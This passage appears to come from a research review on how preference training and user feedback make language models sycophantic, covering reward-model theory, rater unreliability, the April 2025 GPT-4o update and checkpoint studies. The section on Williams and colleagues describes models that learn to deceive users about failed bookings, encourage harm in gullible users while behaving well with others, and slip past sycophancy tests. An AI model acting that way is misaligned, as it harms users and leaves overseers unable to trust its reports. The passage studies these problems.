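Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, not on how far apart their scores are. If every agreeing answer outranks every correction, the procedure returns an agreeing answer whenever the N samples include one. A model that agrees 2% of the time would then return an agreeing answer 48% of the time with N = 32. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning can therefore have quite different effects with the same reward model, which may be one reason Sharma and colleagues' results varied with the method.

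### From comparisons to a reward gap

Optimisation can enlarge a reward gap but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues next ask how it gets into the reward. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer any score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then means choosing scores that make its predicted win rates match the real ones as closely as possible. If a perfect match exists, the scores satisfy

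r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = log(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that raters prefer y to y′. The difference is 0 at a win rate of 50% and negative below it.

Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, tells the reward model nothing about whether agreement is better than correction. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, do that. Shapira and colleagues define their bias statistic on these pairs:

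B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P)), with P the probability that the agreeing answer wins.

If the Bradley–Terry model can match the raters perfectly, B equals the mean reward gap. The result for weak optimisation then implies that a little optimisation makes the model more sycophantic on any prompt where B is positive.

B measures how strongly raters prefer agreement as well as how often, so it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The average agreeing answer scores slightly lower than a correction because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

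The bias is towards whatever the user believes. Raters could favour "yes" for users who believe a claim and "no" for users who reject it, and B would be positive for both groups. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of a debate therefore wouldn't remove the bias.

In practice no set of scores may reproduce the raters' choices exactly, for instance because raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Shapira and colleagues give an artificial example with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also show how large B must be to rule this out. If all win rates on mixed pairs, real and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions are wrong by ε on average, then

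mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If win rates are between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, this guarantee applies only when B exceeds 0.22. Raters with a bias of 0.22 choose agreement in about 56% of mixed pairs, which is roughly the size of the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. Real biases may therefore be too small for the guarantee to cover.

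### Testing the prediction

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' benchmark and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user asks the model whether it is sure of its last answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored all 128 with three open reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

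Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and corrective answers did on the rest. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. Training with such a mixed reward could easily raise some measures of sycophancy and lower others.

The measured gap in reward also predicted the effect of optimisation. Shapira and colleagues ran best-of-N on answers from a different model, which had been through SFT. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. A version of that model with further reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the SFT version, but this is weaker evidence because it covers one pair of checkpoints and does not vary the reward.

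The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Shapira and colleagues obtained the two groups of answers by instructing a model either to support the user or to put factual accuracy first, but the theorem concerns answers that the starting model gives without such instructions. The instruction to agree also told the model not to admit that the user might be wrong, so those answers may sound more assertive and encouraging. Reward models may score that style higher whatever the content, and the experiment didn't control for length or tone. In one of the listed prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing would not be sycophantic. Companies also often use much larger reward models than these, trained on private data.

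### Subtracting the agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They require that training leave the model no more likely to endorse a false belief than it was at the start. Among all models that meet this condition, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. There is exactly one, and a developer can reach it by training as usual with an altered reward:

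corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), applied only when the user's belief is false,

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀).

In the example with a constant gap of 1, λ is 1 at every β, so the penalty exactly cancels the advantage of agreement. A model that agreed half the time continues to do so. If the reward already favours correction, λ is 0 and the penalty has no effect. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also describes a version with a single λ for all prompts, which limits only the average rate of agreement.

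The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove what the starting model already had. The developer must also be able to recognise agreement, including agreement expressed through selective framing, and know which users are mistaken, because penalising agreement with everyone would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. If the detector makes systematic errors, the model will learn to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues kept their correction minimal to preserve the other benefits of preference training, but they did not train a model with it, so nobody knows whether it does.

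Some earlier evidence supports penalties of this general type. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a reward model's internal activations to tell sycophantic answers from others. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, after scaling it to vary three quarters as much as the reward. An open chat model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, with the user saying "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or nothing. GPT-4 judged whether the user's opinion had made the comments more positive.

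As N increased, choosing comments by the ordinary reward widened the difference between the two kinds of user, while choosing by the corrected reward narrowed it. This shows that a reward model contains a usable signal of sycophancy, but the experiment used best-of-N sampling rather than training, and the comments were on poems, which have no correct answer. Papadatos and Freedman penalised sycophancy on every prompt and left the question of whether this harmed other qualities to later work. They also note that probes can be brittle and that the method needs access to the reward model's internals, which companies rarely give.

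### Why raters might favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might prefer agreement. A rater may choose the answer that feels kinder or spares the user embarrassment, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's mistaken belief and reward the answer that looks correct. Papadatos and Freedman add that people can prefer agreeable answers in individual comparisons without wanting a sycophantic assistant overall. A rater who sees only one pair of answers at a time cannot express a preference about the assistant's overall behavior.

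If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater is then the user and shares the user's misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data yield more sycophantic models than data from independent raters, but they haven't tested this. OpenAI's explanation for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 is consistent with the conjecture. The company blamed the update's sycophancy partly on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

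Using independent raters would not remove all of the bias toward agreement. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers were independent, and they still sometimes preferred persuasive falsehoods. Reducing those errors requires better-informed raters who have the time and means to check facts. Raters who know the user is wrong but choose the agreeable answer out of kindness need different instructions instead. The existing data don't show how much of the bias comes from lack of knowledge and how much from kindness, because a label records only which answer the rater preferred.

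### How firmly do raters hold their preferences?

All of this assumes that raters have preferences for the reward model to learn. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested that assumption using choice blindness, a technique from psychology. In the original experiments, people chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had picked it.

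Wu asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. On four trials per participant, the justification page showed the rejected answer labeled as their selection. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an explanation that Lucifer's name came from the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet.

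The 91% figure shows that people often hold these preferences too weakly to recognise them a moment later. It is not an error rate for preference labels, because a real labelling system records the original click and swaps nothing, and Wu's participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their reasons. The participants also agreed with the existing hh-rlhf labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%, which is more direct evidence that the labels are unreliable. The dataset's own researchers had agreed with its raters 63% of the time.

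Wu then trained reward models on hh-rlhf after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing about 16% of them halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters. In a model with 2 billion, it took about 33%. Accuracy, which developers usually check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed. Reversals did far more harm when Wu concentrated them on close calls. Unstable preferences also seem most likely in these cases, since the AI judges that Wu tested accepted false accounts of their choices more readily when their preference had been weak.

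Random labelling errors can shift training towards agreement, even though the errors themselves favour neither side. If raters prefer corrections by the same margin in every mixed pair, random reversals shrink that margin without changing its direction. But reversals shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, which can matter when the margins differ. In the earlier example, where agreement usually won narrowly and occasionally lost badly, B was −0.09. Reversing 10% of the labels at random raises the win rate of the absurd answers from 1% to about 11%. This removes the penalty that had limited agreement and moves B to +0.08.

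A developer may not notice such problems during optimisation either. Wu used each damaged reward model to choose among up to 64 answers per prompt, then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers scored no better than random picks, yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. Wu's participants often disputed the original labels, which came from hh-rlhf, so this test can measure how far the damaged models departed from those labels but not whether the answers were good.

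Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, which need not inherit the biases of human raters. Wu's results with 15 language models as judges suggest caution. Nine of them almost always objected when the experimenter calmly told them they had made a choice they hadn't. When the experimenter named their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. The models that developers might use to avoid human raters' sycophancy are therefore sycophantic themselves. This doesn't show that their labels would be wrong, because nobody argues with a judge in an ordinary labelling run.

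## What happens when users' own ratings become the reward?

Paid raters usually compare two answers side by side, following a developer's guidelines. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down sees one answer, to their own question, and can ignore the buttons. Developers like these clicks because they cost nothing and come from the people who use the product. But the user may hold a mistaken belief that the answer should correct, and the conversation gives the model clues about who will judge its answer. However, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the paid workers behind the hh-rlhf data talked to the model themselves, so they were in much the same position as users.

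### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

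OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also included memory changes and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes that look harmless individually can have this effect when combined. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores corrections 1 point above agreement, and two changes each shift the total by 0.6 points towards agreement. Correction still leads by 0.4 points after either change alone, but agreement leads by 0.2 after both. Shapira and colleagues' theorem then predicts more sycophancy even under weak optimisation.

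OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no pre-release evaluation tracked it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against users' approval and released the update because users liked it.

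Users' reactions therefore influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release it. An A/B test is a poor check on this kind of reward, because a model that has learned to get thumbs-ups from users should also get them in the test.

OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

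### Was the new reward responsible?

OpenAI's accounts make the thumbs signal a plausible cause but don't establish it. In the longer one, OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have shown which ones increased it. Withdrawing the update didn't isolate the cause either, because it reversed all the changes at once. It is also unclear how new the signal was, since the shorter account describes thumbs data as an ordinary part of training and the longer one describes it as an addition. Neither account reports an experiment that changed only the thumbs reward, and outsiders can't rerun the training to do one.

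In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

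| Weight on hearts | Rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Rewarding the model for hearts from users made it more cheerful. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model also learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user wasn't ending the conversation. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

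Han and colleagues' experiment shows that a reward from users' clicks can change a deployed model's manner at the expense of other goals, but it can't confirm OpenAI's explanation because they did not measure sycophancy. The heart reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals because users seldom reward them. The clicks came from an unusual minority. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the 28% increase raised the rate to about 0.128%.

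Users' reactions can also lead developers to change how they train a model. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained models to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

### Simulated users who reward harm

Before either case became public, Williams and colleagues had asked how far a model might go to please its users. They started in 2024 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. They trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers labelled good or bad, like users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the latest model talked to the simulated users, and KTO then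 made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wants to do | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A good short-term experience after doing it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
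| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model almost never showed it outside the advice setting. Repeated rounds can make a rare answer common. For example, if each round multiplied the odds of an answer by 2.7, as in the earlier examples with a one-point lead, an answer given once in 1,000 times would be given about half the time after seven rounds. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also became much more harmful.

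These simulated users were all easy to exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk, where many people would value hard truths. Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style experiment with a mix of users. Background notes described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. The result also held when the notes didn't call these users gullible.

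Targeting raises a model's reward. Suppose the 2% rate encouragement +1 and everyone else rates it −1. A model that encourages all users averages −0.96, while a model that can tell the groups apart can encourage only the 2% and avoid the losses. Targeting is harder with outside raters because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share.

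Two remedies gave disappointing results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harm in therapy-style conversations. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to discourage users from travelling, which is harder to detect.

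Standard tests often failed to detect the harmful behaviour too. Training on exploitable feedback frequently left scores on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests unchanged, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour. OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before release may therefore not be enough unless the tests include the kinds of users and conversations the model was trained on.

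The experiment's main weakness is that Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made its users reward harm. They also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The effects later found with real users were milder: Meta's model became bubbly and said goodbye too often. However, Han and colleagues optimised a weak signal alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and did not look for targeted manipulation.

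### Do people rate sycophantic advice more highly?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether real people prefer an assistant that takes their side. They studied personal conflicts, where there is no answer key, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it endorsed what the user had done. The 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 reported three experiments with 2,405.

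According to *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or didn't. The other 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

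| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with non-sycophantic ones | Imagined dilemmas | Own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | up to 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller in real conflicts but still substantial. In the preprint, they were about one point on a seven-point scale for being in the right and half a point for making amends. The Decoder reports that when participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

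Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use that model again. Each participant rated only one kind of adviser, much as a ChatGPT user rates a single answer. In the live chats, the preprint reports a quality advantage of 0.46 points. If ratings were roughly normal, its confidence interval implies that a random user of the sycophantic model would give a higher rating than a random user of the other model about 59% of the time. This preference is modest and close to the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found among paid raters, but strong optimisation can amplify a preference of this size.

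A developer also cannot tell from the ratings that anything is wrong. Participants judged both kinds of model equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). This may be partly because models seldom tell users outright that they are right, and instead justify the users' conduct in neutral, academic language. Neither a more machine-like tone nor a label identifying the advice as AI-generated protected participants' judgement.

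The live-chat experiment can't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice, because it had no neutral adviser for comparison. Cheng and colleagues told one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may have rated the second model lower partly because they disliked being condemned, and may have been more willing to apologise partly for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues also didn't train a model on these ratings, so the effect of doing so remains an inference.

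### How sycophantic are deployed models?

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for the open model Qwen, so this kind of sycophancy varies greatly among assistants that were all trained on feedback.

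The widely reported figure that AI affirms users "49% more" than people do is easy to misread because the gap is in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and The Decoder gives the models' lead as 38 to 55 points. The average lead of 48 points puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. These percentages exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's actions. In the preprint, the typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of 3,027 requests.

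Developers can also look for sycophancy in real conversations, as Anthropic did in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). The study covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 graded how likely each conversation was to distort the user's view of reality, from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, a model might confirm a user's belief that the government is plotting against them. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Among moderate and severe cases, sycophantic validation was the most common cause, ahead of false precision about things nobody could know, and outright invention was rare.

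The 0.076% isn't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 51%. Their Reddit posts all came from people whom others had judged to be in the wrong, while about 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software. The 0.076% also covers only severe cases, and the grading scale counts ordinary sycophancy as "mild". Claude's developer produced the figure itself, using one Claude model to grade conversations with other Claude models. *Who's in Charge?* reports that over 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and "none" and "mild" are one level apart. The Decoder reports that users initially rated even the problematic conversations positively, so a reward based on those ratings would have encouraged more of them.

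## At which stage of training does sycophancy appear?

If sycophancy comes from raters who like agreement, it should be rare before preference training and common afterwards. Early results conflicted, as Yao and colleagues recount. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and instruction tuning, a form of SFT, strengthened it. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2023) reran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy.

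Some developers now release a checkpoint from every stage, so researchers can follow one model through its training. Three studies did this in 2026. Their conclusions seem to conflict, mostly because each group asked its models different things. Yang and colleagues concluded that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of SFT. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy more than doubled during preference training. Yao and colleagues traced one kind of sycophancy to pretraining and another to the stages after it.

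### How far a claim moves a model

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each consisting of a base model and its descendants. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a suggested answer, and from the probabilities of the answer letters they calculated

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim.

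The model flips to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the gap was 1.25 and the push from the user's remark was 1.61, so the answer flipped.

Post-training, meaning all training after the base model, multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer over its second-best by between 2 and 20, depending on the lineage and the questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, changed by only a few points. In chat format, the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 had a typical lead of 2.1, or odds of about 8 to 1, while the 8-billion-parameter chat version had a lead of 5.9, or about 365 to 1. A user's "I think the answer is B" pushed Llama 3.1 toward B by 2 to 4 on the same scale, at both sizes. A push of 3 divides the odds by 20, so the odds would become more than 2 to 1 in favor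 of the wrong answer for the base model, but would still be 18 to 1 in favor of the original answer for the chat model.

Yao and colleagues report that De Marez and colleagues (2026) also found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer, without making them harder to move. A firmer model is more likely to keep its wrong answers when corrected, as well as its right answers when given bad suggestions, and its firmness doesn't show whether its confidence is justified.

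The researchers also varied who made the claim. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers chose ten such comparisons between claims and checked them in each lineage on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the base model and its released descendant gave more weight to the same claim. Post-training widened the differences several-fold in three lineages but hardly changed them in the Llama 3.1 family.

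This deference therefore seems to come from pretraining. Part of it is only an effect of repeating an answer option, since "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. It is also reasonable to give a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's, so deference is a fault only when it overrides a correct answer the model would otherwise give.

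Yao and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies of sycophancy's origin, and this summary relies on their descriptions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an internal direction associated with sycophancy very early in OLMo 3's pretraining, and it was still present after post-training. This supports an early origin in a model Yao and colleagues did not test, though a model can represent something without acting on it. Gupta and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts and concluded that base models "barely cave" and that alignment training creates the susceptibility. Yao and colleagues reply that counting flips misses the ranking already present in base models. This reply is incomplete, because in their own experiment base models flipped more often than their post-trained versions when the claim came before the question.

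### Giving way after answering

The results change when the user objects after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason or alternative answer. They sorted the questions into fifths by the size of the gap, to compare models on answers held equally firmly. The base models dropped almost none of their correct answers in the firmest fifth and at most about 20% in any other, except for Qwen2.5's base model on its least firm answers. The released chat models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

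Naming an alternative answer had a much larger effect. Post-trained models adopted the user's wrong answer on 12 to 52% of questions they had got right when "I think the answer is X" came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo-2, the generation before OLMo 3, gave up every one of its firmest answers at every post-trained stage. The researchers call this behaviour compliance, because a model weighing evidence should give up a firm answer less readily than a less firm one. The chat version of Qwen2.5 followed the user on nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

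The claim that post-training introduces this behaviour is well supported for bare objections, but it rests on only three base models, because OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Some base models evidently give way too. Llama 3.1, one of the three, did so about half the time when the user named an alternative, however firm its answer had been. Yao and colleagues also cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge.

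Sycophancy increased at different stages of post-training in OLMo-2 and Tülu 3. OLMo-2 gave in more often after DPO than after SFT when a user objected without giving a reason, and the rate rose again in the final model. In Tülu 3, the rate peaked after SFT, and DPO lowered it.

### The same checkpoints under different tests

Yang et al. and Blank et al. tested the same released checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so their results can be compared. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses. On the opinion test, 50% is neutral.

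| Model | Test | Source | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Objection that names no answer | Blank and colleagues | – | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| OLMo 3 | Objection that names a wrong answer | Blank and colleagues | – | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| OLMo 3 | Pressure that names a wrong answer | Yang and colleagues | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| OLMo 3 | Agreement with opinions | Yang and colleagues | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
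| OLMo 3 | Social sycophancy | Yang and colleagues | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 | Objection that names no answer | Blank and colleagues | – | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Tülu 3 | Objection that names a wrong answer | Blank and colleagues | – | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Tülu 3 | Pressure that names a wrong answer | Yang and colleagues | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tülu 3 | Agreement with opinions | Yang and colleagues | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
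| Tülu 3 | Social sycophancy | Yang and colleagues | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The wording of the pushback explains most of the apparent conflict over OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues measured the rise from 12.5% to 31.6% using 11 objections that included no specific answer, such as "That's wrong! Try again." They also tried six that included a wrong answer, but the SFT checkpoint already yielded to those 97.5% of the time, so DPO had almost no room to raise the rate. In Yang and colleagues' test, all the factual pressure included a specific answer, and there too DPO added little. On Tülu 3, all three groups, including Yao and colleagues, found that DPO made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer.

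Yang and colleagues also tested SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, bringing their comparisons of SFT with preference training to nine. In each, the SFT checkpoint had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points. Those four include all three OLMo 3 comparisons, which also suggests something particular about that model's preference stage. The 92% figure overstates SFT's share because a neutral model wouldn't score zero. On the opinion test, where 50% is neutral, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint exceeded that baseline by 83% as much as the model did after DPO.

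The factual test in that study mixes the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues separate. The researchers applied eight forms of pressure to each question, four as a reply to the model's answer and four as a note before the question. Some forms added a claim of expertise, a fabricated argument or a fabricated citation. This mix also makes the base models' high scores, 59 to 78%, hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues gave base models a transcript ending in "Revised Answer:", which invites a change, and never gave them a bare objection. The scores therefore don't contradict the finding that base models mostly withstand bare objections.

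The choice of questions also affects the measured rates. Blank and colleagues used only questions that all 49 checkpoints in their study answered correctly, including one checkpoint that scored 28% on MMLU. Only 7.3% of the exam's questions qualified, and most were about simple facts. Models are probably confident in those answers, so the rates for bare objections are likely to be lower than on harder questions. The advantage is that every checkpoint faced the same questions. In the other two studies, each checkpoint was challenged on the questions it had answered correctly, and that set changes from stage to stage. Yao and colleagues partly correct for this by comparing answers with equal gaps.

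The grading may account for some of the remaining difference. In Blank and colleagues' second turn, a model could write only a letter. Yang and colleagues let models write hundreds of tokens, which may help a model rediscover its answer to a maths problem, and used GPT-5.4 mini to mark the result. Half of their questions were medical, and GPT-5.4 mini compared long answers to those questions with a shortened reference text, so it could count a change of emphasis as an error. DPO raised OLMo 3's overall rate only slightly, because the rate rose from 47% to 54% on maths but fell from 87% to 82% on medicine.

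A model can become more sycophantic about opinions while becoming less sycophantic about facts. After SmolLM3 was trained on reasoning text, but before its SFT, it agreed with users' opinions 96% of the time, the highest rate for any of its checkpoints, but dropped correct answers only 24.5% of the time, the lowest rate. On the same opinion test, the three base models agreed with users 71 to 72% of the time, which is closer to Perez and colleagues' early result than to nostalgebraist's.

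The social test is the best evidence for SFT's role. The average score rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, even after the researchers removed the base models' incoherent replies. But that filter left only 15 to 48% of the base models' replies. Much of the increase was also in validating users' feelings and avoiding direct advice, which may reflect a model learning to sound like an assistant. Preference training then changed OLMo 3's style more than its average score shows. On posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, validation rose from 74% to 88%, while acceptance of the writer's premise fell from 88% to 71%.

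### How neutral preference data can carry the trait

OLMo 3's preference stage is unusual because of who wrote the answers. In 125,000 of its roughly 260,000 pairs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the preferred answer and the 0.6-billion version wrote the rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained on each half separately. The judged pairs raised the rate of capitulation from 12.5% to 21%, and the large-against-small pairs to 35%. (A fuller table in their paper gives 38% for the latter.)

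If one model C writes every preferred answer and another model R writes every rejected one, a label says only which model wrote the answer. Learning to predict the labels then means learning to tell C's writing from R's. The scores that do this best under the Bradley–Terry model are, up to a constant,

r(x, y) = log p_C(y | x) − log p_R(y | x).

Putting these scores into the closed form given earlier produces

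π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · (p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x))^β / Z.

Training therefore makes the model more likely to do whatever C does more often than R, whether or not anyone wanted it. The large Qwen3 model gave way to bare objections 13.6% of the time, and the small one 0.6%. If the formula applied directly to such objections, with β set to 0.5 for illustration, a model that initially gave way 12.5% of the time would end at about 42%. With the labels reversed, it would end at about 3%. The measured rates were 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the reversed ones.

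The formula does not explain why the effect extends to users' objections, since the training data contain hardly any. Only 4% of the full dataset consists of multi-turn conversations. The researchers found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and none of the replies to those corrections was sycophantic. The model must have generalised from differences in ordinary answers to its behaviour when users object.

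The preference data also appear to lack the bias toward agreement that explains sycophancy in Shapira and colleagues' theory. Blank and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the user's position. About 6% of preferred answers did, and the share was slightly higher among rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, raters preferred it 10.6% of the time. In the theory's terms, that is a log-odds of −2.1, so training should have reduced agreement with false beliefs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it concerns the prompts on which people compare answers, and these data include almost no comparisons of responses to pushback. But a developer who checked the data for rewarded agreement would have found no sign of it.

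To test the explanation, the researchers trained models on answers from 15 other pairs of writers, always taken from the same model family. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' own rates of sycophancy predicted the trained model's rate well (R² = 0.76). In most of these pairs, though, the more sycophantic writer was also the larger one, so the trait might travel with ability. Two cases separate size from sycophancy, and they point in different directions:

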